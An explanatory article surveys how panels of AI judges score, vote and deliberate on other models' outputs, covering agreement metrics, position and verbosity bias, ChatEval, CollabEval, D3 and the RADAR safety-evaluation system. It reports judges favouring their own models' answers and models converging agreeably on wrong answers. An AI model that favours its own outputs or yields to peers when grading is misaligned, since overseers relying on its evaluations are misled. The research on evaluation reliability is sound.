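# Deliberation among AI judges: how models critique one another's evaluations, and the risks

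## Why several AI judges are made to discuss an evaluation

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of the evaluation of other language models. A model in this role, called a judge, reads output such as an essay or an answer to a medical question and returns a score, a preference between two candidates or a written critique. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists the main uses of these verdicts: comparing models, supplying the reward signal for reinforcement learning, and filtering machine-written training data. Some evaluations give the same item to a panel of judges. In some panels, the judges also read one another's scores and reasons and may revise their own, which is called deliberation.

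AI judges filled a gap between two older methods. Human raters understand nuance, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, cost almost nothing but work poorly when good answers to a question can differ widely. A language model can follow written grading instructions and quickly apply them to thousands of items.

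### How a model acts as a judge

The evaluator writes a prompt that contains the task, the output to grade and usually a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a scale for each. The rubric for the Korean essay test in *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026), for example, has scales from 1 to 5 for content, organisation and expression. The judge replies with its marks and often a rationale, the written reasons for them.

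*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the formats that are still standard. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer at a time. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either format can include a reference solution, which helps most in mathematics. Pairwise comparison detects small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single-answer grading scales better, but it can miss small differences, and its scores tend to shift when the judge model is replaced.

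When OpenAI's GPT-4 judged answers to ten maths questions, with the answers to each presented in both orders, it passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, the failures fell to 3. Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, and that the wrong answers it was judging had misled it. A judge that reads other judges' verdicts could be misled in the same way.

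### Checking a judge against human raters

Researchers usually test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with a human reference, which consists of the scores or labels that human raters gave the same items. Song and colleagues, for instance, used the average of two human raters' marks on each of 600 essays.

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the reference. By this measure Zheng and colleagues found GPT-4 in agreement with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Guessing also produces matches, however, so many papers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for them:

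κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two labels are equally common, a judge that matches the reference on 80% of items has a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges and found 85% raw agreement on the MT-Bench questions but a kappa of only about 0.48. Part of that gap may arise because their raw figure leaves out ties between answers.

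Scores on a scale need other measures. Spearman's rank correlation ranks the items by the judge's scores and by the human scores, then compares the two rankings. It is 1 when they are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Kendall's tau also compares the rankings, by counting the pairs of items that both place in the same order. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures how far the judge's scores are from the reference scores. It is the square root of the average squared difference, so it is expressed in points on the scale and large misses weigh more than small ones.

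A judge can do well on rank correlation and badly on RMSE. If it marks every essay one point too low, its rank correlation is a perfect 1, but its RMSE is one point. That error hardly matters for a league table, but it would fail many students who should have passed.

### What goes wrong with a single judge

Three biases recur in the literature. AI judges tend to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt (position bias), to prefer longer answers regardless of quality (verbosity bias), and to rate output from their own model above equally good output from another (self-preference).

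Position bias was severe in early judges. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two similar answers and then swapped their order, it kept its verdict in 65% of cases, while Anthropic's Claude-v1 did so in 24%. A simple remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Newer models need this less. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured how many more verdicts change when the answers are swapped than when the judge sees the same prompt again. For five language-model judges from 2026, the figure was at most 6 in 100, compared with 37 and 21 for two older judges.

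Verbosity bias in AI judges has shifted from favouring padding to penalising it. Zheng and colleagues padded the lists in 23 answers by rewording and repeating their items, and two of their three judges preferred the padded version 91% of the time. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 judges penalise padding, even rejecting the better answer when it is the padded one. Across the ordinary, unpadded answers that Norman and colleagues used, length had almost no relation to the verdict.

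Self-preference has proved harder to remove and to measure, since a model that picks its own answer may simply have written the best one. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four companies answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each answer received from its own model with the average rank it received from the other seven. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The models may prefer a familiar style, or a model that believes something false about a drug may also approve of an answer that repeats it.

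More capable judges are not necessarily fairer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers with nearly equal quality scores and found that more capable models often showed no less self-preference than weaker ones, and sometimes more. However, *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks which also tests the three models it uses as graders, found no strong pattern of judges favouring models from their own family.

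Asking the same judge again does not correct its biases. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly while showing strong position bias. Averaging repeated verdicts reduces random variation but does not remove bias. To offset the bias, an evaluator needs another judge that errs in a different direction.

### Panels that vote

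Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, built the panel that later work usually starts from. They replaced one large judge, GPT-4, with three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each judge scored the item without seeing what the others had written. A fixed rule then combined the scores, by majority vote for correct-or-incorrect decisions and by averaging for marks from 1 to 5.

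On questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the panel reached a kappa of 0.763 with human raters, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. Its ranking of chatbots was also closer to the ranking from public votes, with a Kendall's tau of 0.778 compared with 0.667, and it cost seven to eight times less to run. The panel also reduced self-preference, as intended. In one set of tests, each model that also served as a judge inflated its own accuracy score more than any other judge did, while the panel's errors varied least across the models being scored.

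But some of the panel's lead over GPT-4 came from the prompt. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to overthink the task, its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed most of the gap. On another dataset, Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel that included it. The safer conclusion is that a mixed panel protects the evaluator from relying on a single bad judge, since nobody knows beforehand which model will suit a given task. *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2025) later extended the idea to 20 models, which ranked one another's replies to interpersonal conflicts. The council's ranking was more consistent with human evaluations than any individual judge's.

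### From voting to deliberation

A vote discards the judges' reasons. Suppose one judge notices that an essay misdates a treaty, and two others miss the error. The judge that was right loses two to one, and the others never see the observation that could have changed the outcome. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to err on the same items. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) puts the worth of 32 judges at about two independent votes on one measure.

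Deliberation tries to use information that a vote discards. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) describes the hope that judges with different priorities will challenge one another, as a panel of human assessors would, and so correct each other's blind spots. In ChatEval, an early system of this kind, judges with different personas discussed an answer before scoring it.

The technique of having AI judges revise their evaluations after reading their peers' came from work on problem solving. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the same question to several copies of a ChatGPT model. Each copy answered alone, then received the other copies' answers and reasoning, with an instruction to use them as additional advice and give an updated response. The researchers could repeat this step for any number of rounds, but most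 of their tests used three copies and two rounds.

In one illustration of such an exchange, two copies of a model calculated the number of gems in a chest that held 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first copy set up the wrong equation and answered 225. The second worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. After reading this, the first copy corrected its ruby count but still had the emeralds wrong, and answered 560. After another reading, it reached 595. The second copy's working contained a step that the first had lacked and that anyone could check.

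On 100 arithmetic problems, a single copy was right 67% of the time, a majority vote of several copies 69%, and the group that exchanged answers 82%. On 100 school maths problems, the group that exchanged answers scored 85% and the vote 81%, a difference well within the margin of error. In some cases every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still finished with the right one. But Du and colleagues reported that groups nearly always converged, sometimes on a wrong answer, which the copies then confidently affirmed. They described the models as rather "agreeable", and found that prompts that made each copy keep its own solution for longer led to better final answers.

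They called their method debate, and much of the later literature on judging follows them. But nobody in it has to defend a side, and they themselves set it apart from the debate that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018 for checking powerful AI systems, in which agents argue and a human decides. The procedures differ in what each model reads and in who settles the matter:

| Procedure | What each model reads | What settles the verdict |
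|---|---|---|
| Voting | The item only | A count or an average of independent judgements |
| Deliberation | The item, plus other judges' scores, rationales or both | A count or average of the revised judgements, or a final judge that reads them |
| Debate | The item, plus the arguments of an opponent | A separate judge, human or model |

You et al. also distinguish plain voting from richer forms of evaluation, but they use a different criterion. Under theirs, adding judges or giving them new role names is not enough. The judges must either carry out distinct checks, such as one for each aspect of an answer, or use one another's findings or reasons when they reassess the item. A panel that divides up the checking can therefore qualify without any deliberation.

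### Three judges and one essay

Grading an essay is a harder case for deliberation than counting gems, because it often has no step that everyone can check. Suppose three judges score an essay 4, 3 and 2 on a five-point scale, and the human reference score is 4. Their average is 3, one point too low. After reading one another's scores and rationales, all three give the essay a 3 in the next round, so they now agree but their average is still one point too low.

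Some measures would nonetheless record an improvement. Before the discussion the judges' errors were 0, 1 and 2 points, which gives an RMSE across the three of √(5/3), or about 1.29. Afterwards each is wrong by 1 point and the RMSE is 1. The reason is a piece of arithmetic that holds for any panel:

average squared error of the judges = squared error of their mean + variance of their scores

Before the discussion, the judges' mean squared error is 5/3, the sum of the squared error of their mean score (1) and the variance (2/3). The discussion removes the variance but leaves the error of the mean unchanged, so the mean squared error falls to 1. It also leads the only judge who had the right score to abandon it.

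The same three judges could have had a better discussion if the one that gave a 4 had noticed that the essay's last paragraph answers an objection, an answer the other two had marked as missing. If its rationale pointed to that paragraph, and the others checked it and moved up to 4, the panel's error would fall to zero. Both discussions end in unanimity, so an evaluator who sees only the final scores cannot tell which was better without a human reference score. Every design of this kind therefore raises the question of when exchanging judgements adds information and when it only produces agreement.

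## What the judges tell one another, and in what order

The judges in a panel communicate only through a program, which runs each model separately and copies parts of one model's output into another model's prompt. The program's designer decides whether each judge answers alone first, which parts of whose output it reads next, and whether the judges take turns.

### Answering alone first

Many designs begin with a private round, in which each judge reads only the item and the rubric. The evaluator can then compare the majority vote from this round with the verdict reached after discussion. If the judges speak in turn from the start, only the first speaker answers independently, and the evaluator never learns what the others would have said on their own.

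Some panels stop after the private round but still use the judges' reasons. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines how AI agents check the engineering simulations they write. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each classify an agent's work independently, with a short rationale for every label and a flag for uncertainty. A final judge then reads all three evaluations along with the original material. It may keep, remove or add labels, including ones that all three judges missed. This prevents the three judges from swaying one another, but also from correcting one another or objecting if the final judge misreads them.

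### Full assessments with quoted evidence

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes an unusually full exchange. At New York University's business school, a voice agent examined 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026 on a course about managing AI products. A council of three models, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, graded the transcripts. In the private round, each model scored five criteria, such as problem framing and experimentation, from 0 to 4 points each and quoted the transcript to support every score.

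In the second round, each model received the other two assessments, including their scores, justifications and quotations. It could keep or change its own scores, but had to cite the transcript either way. Claude, as final judge, then used both rounds to produce a grade out of 20 and written feedback.

One student had worked on a tool that flags risky clauses in contracts. A judge lowered its score for problem framing to 3 because another judge had pointed out that the student never worked through the project's second-order effects. The same judge kept its score of 4 for risk and ethics. When another judge complained that the student had ignored governance, the first judge replied by citing the student's proposal for an "escalation path to in-house lawyers". A reader can check the basis for both decisions in the transcript.

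The discussion greatly increased agreement. The last row of the table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several raters and corrects for chance. The conventional threshold for good agreement is 0.8.

| Agreement on individual criteria | Autumn 2025, before → after | Spring 2026, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All three scores identical | 29% → 74% | 49% → 86% |
| Scores two or more points apart | 11% → 1% | 1% → 0% |
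| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.52 → 0.86 | 0.65 → 0.90 |

It is less clear that the grades became more accurate. In the autumn, Gemini's first-round average was 16.3 out of 20, GPT-5's was 13.7 and Claude's was 13.0. After the exchange, Gemini's fell by 1.3 points, while GPT-5's rose by 0.3 and Claude's by 0.9. The average of the three was 14.3 both before and after. Ipeirotis and Rizakos take the large drop by Gemini, the most lenient judge, as a sign of real revision rather than compromise. But Gemini also started furthest from the average, so compromise would have produced the same pattern. The written justifications are better evidence for their reading, and individual students' grades may have become more accurate in ways that the class averages don't show.

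The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded all 36 autumn exams. The instructor's marks were closest to those of Gemini, the judge whose marks the discussion had changed the most. After reading the evidence behind the stricter scores, the instructor accepted most of them. The comparison was informal, and the instructor had been lenient partly because the course had covered some topics poorly. Ipeirotis and Rizakos claim only that their council is reliable, meaning that its members agree, and leave open whether its grades are correct.

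Gemini was still the most lenient judge after the discussion, scoring 1.08 points above Claude in the autumn and 0.38 above it in the spring. Ipeirotis and Rizakos kept it anyway because, they argued, a lenient judge forces the strict ones to defend their deductions. They send an exam to a human if Claude and GPT-5 differ by more than one point, or if Gemini is more than two points from the midpoint of their scores. In the spring, this rule flagged one of the 37 exams.

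Other designs share less. Song and colleagues, for example, tested a condition in which each judge read the other's rationale with every number masked.

### Confidence

A judge can also report how sure it is, so that the others know when to take its view more seriously. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) adds a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each message. But models often express high confidence in wrong answers, and other models might ignore even accurate scores or respond badly to them. The paper proposes using reinforcement learning, first to make a model's stated confidence match its real accuracy and then to teach models to use the confidence of others.

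Without such training, confidence ratings may carry almost no information. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams of Qwen, Llama or Ministral models solved problems together and rated their confidence out of 100. Depending on the model, between 78.5% and 95.6% of ratings were exactly 100. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, every member reported the same figure. On one set of hard arithmetic problems, Ministral's average confidence was 98.1 and its accuracy was 14.4%. These were tests of problem solving, and models might rate their confidence more carefully when they grade an essay. But a designer who wants to weight judges by confidence should first check that the ratings vary.

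### Names, and a second round that opens only on disagreement

Most prompts for deliberation tell a model which answer is its own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue that this can lead a model to defer to another's answer when its own was better founded, or to cling to its own despite good counter-evidence. They propose removing the labels so that the model doesn't know which argument it wrote. The oral-examination council removes only some of the labels. Each judge knows which assessment is its own but sees the other two as "Peer 1" and "Peer 2", so it cannot defer to a model because of its reputation.

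In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, Dietrich (2026) tested whether the names of the models matter. The test used TRUST, a system that rates political statements from −2 to +2 on their argument, respect for opponents and emotional appeal. Three judges, one instructed to be critical, one balanced and one charitable, first score a statement separately. If their scores differ by more than a set threshold, each judge reads the other two's scores and reasoning in a second round and may revise its own scores. A fixed rule then takes the median on each scale and converts the result to a grade from A to E.

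In one case, the statement was that a minimum wage of $20 an hour would reduce poverty without significant job losses. GPT-5.2, the balanced judge, scored the argument 0. Claude also gave it 0, and Gemini gave it −1. After reading the other two judges' evaluations, GPT-5.2 changed its score to −1. If the others kept their scores, this change moved the panel's median from 0 to −1.

The threshold saves money when judges agree, but a mistake they all share never reaches a second round. How often the second round opened depended heavily on the models. With three different models in the roles, it opened in 105 of 150 evaluations and brought the scores back within the threshold in 61% of those cases. With Gemini in all three roles, it opened 135 times but brought the scores back within the threshold in only 30% of those cases. With GPT-5.2 in all three, it opened 58 times. Dietrich had lowered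 the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 to get more second rounds, so they opened more often than they would in normal use.

To measure the influence of names, Dietrich calculated how far each judge moved towards the average of the other two, first with names visible and then hidden. With names visible in the second round, the average movement ranged from 0.22 points for the all-Claude panel to 0.64 for the all-GPT panel. Hiding them in that round changed the movement by less than 0.02 points for every panel. Dietrich then also hid the name of the model that gives all three judges background facts before they score. This reduced the movement by 0.03 to 0.09 points in the three single-model panels and increased it by 0.03 in the mixed panel.

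The data are too noisy to support Dietrich's conclusions from this reversal, that mixed panels are more robust and that designers should hide names everywhere. None of the differences is statistically significant. Dietrich twice ran the condition with all names visible, and for Gemini the two runs differed by 0.06 points, a larger difference than three of the four effects. The experiment does show that judges moved towards one another whether or not they knew which models they were reading.

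### Who reads whom

A designer can also restrict which judges read which. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) compares five arrangements on questions that models answer together, and each carries over to judging:

- **No communication.** All models answer alone, and the most common answer wins.
- **Full mesh.** All answer alone, then each reads everyone else's answer and may revise.
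- **Chain.** The models answer one after another in a random order, and each reads all the answers before its own.
- **Hub.** All but one answer alone, and the remaining model reads their answers before it gives its own.
- **Tree.** Models at the bottom answer alone, and each model above them reads two answers and passes its own upwards.

The arrangements differ a good deal in how many assessments the program has to deliver. In a full mesh of ten judges, each judge reads the assessments of the nine others, which makes 90 deliveries in every round of revision. A chain of ten needs 45 and a hub needs nine. The arrangements also spread influence differently. In a full mesh every judge has the same access, but in a chain the first judge reads no other assessments and every later judge reads the first judge's.

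### ChatEval: taking turns or answering together

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatEval*, were among the first to compare such schemes for judging. Their judges were copies of a single model, either ChatGPT or GPT-4, with different personas, and they communicated in one of three ways:

- **One by one.** The judges speak in a fixed order, and each reads everything said before its turn, including earlier in the same round.
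- **Simultaneous.** All judges write at the same time and read one another's messages only in the next round, so nobody gains from speaking first.
- **Simultaneous with a summariser.** The judges again write at the same time, but an extra model condenses the messages after each round and gives every judge the summary.

The program did not ask the judges to reach a consensus. It took a majority vote on comparisons and an average on scores.

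Chan and colleagues tested the system on 80 open-ended questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a smaller model, Vicuna-13B. They measured accuracy against the majority view of three human annotators. Replacing a single judge with two that spoke one by one for two rounds raised accuracy from 53.8% to 60.0% for ChatGPT judges and from 61.3% to 63.8% for GPT-4 judges. Those gains amount to five more correct verdicts for ChatGPT and two for GPT-4.

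Other results in the paper suggest that a difference of two questions means little. Three ChatGPT judges speaking one by one for two rounds scored 60% in one test and 62.5% in another, although the two tests may have used different personas. On a separate task, rating replies in conversations, discussion raised GPT-4's average rank correlation with human raters from 0.658 to 0.684. But the correlation fell from 0.774 to 0.722 on one of the four criteria, whether a reply made good use of the facts supplied.

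The communication schemes differed by slightly more. The one-by-one scheme, in which judges take turns, reached 60%, and both simultaneous schemes reached 55%, a gap of four questions. Chan and colleagues call turn-taking more effective. It lets a judge answer a point within the same round, but a difference this small on one old model is weak evidence for preferring it.

The personas seemed to matter more. When both judges received the same description, as annotators in a text evaluation task, accuracy went back to 53.8%, the same as a single judge's. Two copies of a model with the same instructions add little to each other's evaluations. Adding personas helped up to three or four judges, but accuracy fell with a fifth. Accuracy showed no upward trend with more rounds. Chan and colleagues suggest that the growing transcript may make the prompt harder for the model to handle.

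They also print a sample discussion in which judges with the personas Alice, Bob and Carol compare two lists of advice on dealing with stress. Alice prefers the second list because it has more detail. Bob accepts that but says the first is more concise, and asks whether the extra detail helps. Carol considers the two equally valuable. In the next round Alice repeats her preference, Bob says that it depends on the reader, and Carol agrees with Bob. The verdict is a tie, which matches the human reference. But the judges only weigh detail against brevity, and none of them finds an error or a fact that the others had overlooked. A tie is also the natural compromise when judges cannot settle such a question.

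### What the first speaker gains

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) measured how much it matters which model speaks first when a group answers multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and mathematics. Each group had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The models spoke in turn for four rounds, then took a majority vote. The researchers tested ten such groups on the same 798 questions, once with the stronger model first and once with it last.

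The study measured influence on the questions where the strong and weak models, asked alone, gave different answers. When the group ended on one of those two answers, it was the strong model's 79.8% of the time if the strong model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Group accuracy was 68.8% with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last. The strong model alone scored 62.3%, so the weak models contributed something in both orders.

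Xu and colleagues call this a first-speaker bias, but the strong model may have deferred to a majority more than to an early speaker. When it spoke last, it followed two copies of the same weaker model, which had often already agreed on an answer. *The Cost of Consensus* supports that explanation for a different format, in which models read all the other answers at once. Its models tended to adopt the most common answer, not the one listed first.

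Instructions can offset some of the disadvantage. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points when Xu and colleagues told the strong model to be less agreeable and let it speak last, and fell by 5.1 points when they told it to be more agreeable.

The first speaker's influence does not always last. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral persona discuss political topics in all six speaking orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, all three personas leaned right in the early rounds if the Republican had spoken first, and left if the Democrat had. By the closing remarks, their attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or the neutral persona had spoken first.

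### How often judges change their verdicts

The effect of order also depends on the model. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide who was at fault in 1,000 everyday moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In the simultaneous format, two models answered separately. If they disagreed, they read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds.

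GPT changed its verdict on 3.1% of the dilemmas when paired with Claude and 0.6% when paired with Gemini. Claude and Gemini changed theirs on 28% to 41%, depending on the partner. These percentages include the many dilemmas on which both models agreed from the start. GPT and Claude initially disagreed on 339 of the 1,000 dilemmas. Claude changed its verdict on 282 of those (about 83%) and GPT on 31 (about 9%), so a panel of these two would mostly return GPT's opinion.

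GPT rarely changed its verdict when the models answered simultaneously, but when they took turns and Claude spoke first, GPT agreed with it in the first round nearly 90% of the time. The two had agreed on 66% of dilemmas when they answered separately. When GPT spoke first, they agreed in the first round on only about 40%, so Claude seems to have disagreed more often after reading GPT's verdict than it would have without it.

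A statistical model of all the discussions separates a judge's tendency to keep its own verdict from its tendency to follow others. For GPT, the odds of choosing a verdict were 8.3 times higher if it had chosen the same one in the previous round, and 8.7 times higher for each other model that had already chosen it in the current round. For Claude, the second figure was 1.05, almost no effect. GPT therefore tended to keep a verdict it had already given, and to follow others when it had not yet given one. A private first round makes a large difference to the outcome for a model like GPT.

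Judges that answer simultaneously can swap positions instead of agreeing, because each moves towards the other at the same moment. Sachdeva and van Nuenen repeated the simultaneous format with a prompt that gave more weight to reaching a consensus. GPT changed its verdict 5 times as often as before with Claude and 18 times as often with Gemini, but the share of dilemmas that ended in agreement rose by much less. In some cases the two models had swapped positions.

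These dilemmas have no correct answer, so the study measures how models change their positions, not whether the changes are improvements. It also ran each experiment only once, on models that have since been replaced several times. Newer work suggests that models change their positions much less in some settings. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), the models kept their original option in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases over a whole discussion. When the researchers instructed one model to oppose the message it had received, it always wrote a disagreement, but the positions still rarely changed. An evaluator who wants to know whether judges influence one another should therefore compare their verdicts, not the tone of their messages.

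### CollabEval: a private start, then turns

*CollabEval* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these choices in one procedure. Four judges, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, first evaluate the item separately. Each returns a verdict, a confidence score and a justification. If the verdicts agree, the process ends. Otherwise the judges take turns discussing the item, and the program shuffles their order to spread any advantage of position. Each judge reads all the first-round judgements and whatever the earlier speakers have added, then states where it agrees or disagrees and updates its verdict.

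The program checks for consensus after every round. It ends the discussion after three rounds, or sooner if no judge changes its verdict in a round. If the judges still disagree, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the whole history and acts as final judge.

Qian and colleagues tested the system on 1,600 news summaries, which judges scored from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and on two samples of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers. The table compares the system's accuracy with that of the best single judge they report for each test.

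| Test | CollabEval | Best single judge reported |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: relevance | 49.5% | 47.7% (Claude 3 Sonnet) |
| Summaries: coherence | 40.4% | 38.9% (Claude 3 Haiku) |
| Summaries: fluency | 46.9% | 46.8% (Claude 3 Sonnet) |
| Summaries: consistency | 48.2% | 55.9% (Mistral Large) |
| Chatbot answers, first sample | 60.2% | 59.7% (Llama 3 70B) |
| Chatbot answers, second sample | 51.5% | 50.5% (Mistral Large) |

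Qian and colleagues write that CollabEval consistently outperforms single judges, but Mistral Large alone beat it by 7.7 points on consistency (whether a summary is faithful to its article). Haiku scored 12.6% and Sonnet 46.9%, so the panel improved on its weaker members but lost much of its best member's advantage. Its gains elsewhere are between 0.1 and 1.8 points. Some of that improvement may come from the final judge, a newer model than the four on the panel. Qian and colleagues did not test that model on its own.

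Like the voting panel of Verga and colleagues, CollabEval protected the evaluator from a single bad judge. Llama 3 scored 22.8% on relevance, and all its errors there were ratings that were too high. CollabEval still reached 49.5% with Llama 3 on the panel.

Longer discussions added almost nothing. On relevance, accuracy was 49.4% with one round of discussion, 49.5% with two and 48.5% with three.

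Qian and colleagues also tried a version without the private round. One judge gave its assessment, the next reviewed it and added its own, and so on, with a majority vote if they disagreed. This version scored 57.7% and 48.7% on the two samples of chatbot answers, 2.5 and 2.8 points below CollabEval. The lower scores are consistent with early judges swaying later ones, but this version also lacked CollabEval's stronger final judge.

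## Assigned roles: critics, advocates, strict and lenient judges

An evaluator who wants more varied judgements can pay for models from several companies, or simply give each judge a different role in its prompt. In ChatEval, a pair of judges that shared one role description did no better than a single judge.

Some roles define what a judge looks for. One judge might check a response against a list of safety rules while another searches it for hidden meanings. Other roles deliberately bias the judge. An advocate defends one answer whatever its merits, a critic finds fault with another judge's evaluation, and a strict judge withholds marks unless the evidence is clear. The designer then relies on an opposing role, or on whoever gives the verdict, to correct for that bias.

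### D3: advocates, a judge and a jury

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026) models its evaluator on a courtroom. Each of two answers to a question has at least one advocate, who is prompted to write a "fierce defense" of at most 100 words and encouraged to use rhetoric. A judge scores both sides' arguments from 1 to 20 on criteria such as relevance, accuracy and depth. Five jurors then read the anonymised transcript and vote. Their personas are a retired ethics professor, a young environmental activist, a business owner, a social worker and a technology entrepreneur. The majority wins, and the judge's scores break ties. The jurors never see one another's votes, so only the advocates argue with one another.

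In the one-round form, three advocates per answer write at the same time, and a model merges their arguments into one defence. In the multi-round form, each answer has one advocate, who reads the judge's feedback and the opponent's last argument before writing again. The exchange ends when the scores stabilise or the token budget runs out, and 58% ended by the second round.

GPT-4-Turbo played every role in the main tests, which compared verdicts with human preferences on MT-Bench questions:

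| Procedure | Accuracy | Kappa | Tokens per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 0.45 | 850 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 0.52 | 2,800 |
| D3, one round | 85.1% | 0.58 | 3,050 |
| D3, several rounds | 86.3% | 0.60 | 4,650 |

Most of the gain came from having more jurors. One juror without a persona scored 72.5%, five without personas scored 81.3%, and five with personas scored 85.1%. The choice of personas hardly mattered. On a sample of 120 questions, jurors with the five chosen personas scored 86.1%, those with random sets of five from a pool of 50 averaged 85.9%, and those without personas scored 82.7%.

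It is unclear what the advocates contributed. The lone juror without a persona has exactly the same accuracy and kappa as the single judge, which judged without advocates. If that juror also had none, the difference between one juror and five includes the advocates' effect. Otherwise, the advocates did not change the lone juror's accuracy or kappa.

Harrasse and colleagues also offer a proof that using several advocates per answer widens the expected gap between the scores of a better and a worse answer. The proof uses the best defence of each answer and assumes that the better answer gains more from this selection. That need not be true, because extra advocates also give a weak answer more chances of a persuasive defence. Suppose the defence of a good answer always scores 18, while the defence of a weak answer scores 10 or 18 equally often. With one advocate each, the expected gap is 18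 − 14 = 4 points. With three, the weak answer's best defence scores 18 seven times out of eight, so it averages 17 and the gap shrinks to 1.

D3's advantage also depended on the model. With Llama-3-70B in every role, D3's one-round version scored 73.9% on 100 questions and ChatEval scored 73.1%, a difference of about one question.

### Roles for safety evaluation

A safety evaluator often has to decide whether a model's reply to a harmful request gives the user real help. Some dangerous replies break an obvious rule, and others contain nothing forbidden but hint at where to look. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, split the work between four models:

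- **Auditor (GPT-5).** It checks the reply against explicit safety rules.
- **Vulnerability detector (Grok-3).** It looks for risks that break no rule, such as euphemisms, or partial information that a user could complete elsewhere.
- **Critic (Llama 3.1 8B).** It asks whether the auditor has applied the rules too rigidly and whether the detector's worries rest on far-fetched assumptions.
- **Arbiter (DeepSeek-R1).** It reads the whole discussion and gives the verdict as final judge.

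In one example, a user asks how to make a "magic water" that lets people "see their ancestors". The reply mentions a "prophet's tea" from traditional rituals and suggests reading about herbalism. The auditor passes the reply because it finds no forbidden content, while the detector reads "magic water" as a euphemism for an illegal drug. The critic tells the auditor that it relied too much on keywords. The auditor can check for itself what the detector noticed, and in the next round it changes its verdict to unsafe.

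On 800 difficult cases labelled by human experts, RADAR was right 97.4% of the time. The best single evaluator, a safety-trained model called Llama Guard 3, was right 90.2% of the time. The division of labour seems to have helped most with unsafe replies that broke no explicit rule. RADAR caught 93.5% of these, compared with 80.3% for DeepSeek-R1 alone and 43.5% for Llama 3.1 alone. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues report an improvement of 28.87%, which matches the relative gain on one public dataset, where accuracy rose from 61.3% to 79.0%.

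Without roles, the same four models scored 91.8% when they judged separately and voted, and 92.6% when they discussed each case freely before voting. The full system scored 4.8 points higher than free discussion. This is the main evidence for the roles, but the version without roles also replaced the arbiter with a vote, so the roles may not account for the whole difference.

The prompts differ in another way that favours RADAR. Chen and colleagues tell all of RADAR's roles that the request is an attempt to trick the model, and they give the auditor the safety rules. In the prompt they print for single judges, which they also used for the independent vote, they ask only whether the reply is safe. RADAR's fuller instructions may account for some of its gain. The comparison also puts GPT-5 at a disadvantage, because the 800 cases are ones it had marked as uncertain.

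Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, asked whether assigning roles could make small, cheap models good enough for safety evaluation. Their system first screens out obvious refusals and selects the five safety aspects most relevant to the case. A critic then argues that the reply is unsafe, a defender offers more innocent readings, and a judge reads the exchange and gives a risk score from 1 to 10. The same small model plays all three roles. The exchange stops early if the critic and the defender agree on the risk level or start to repeat themselves.

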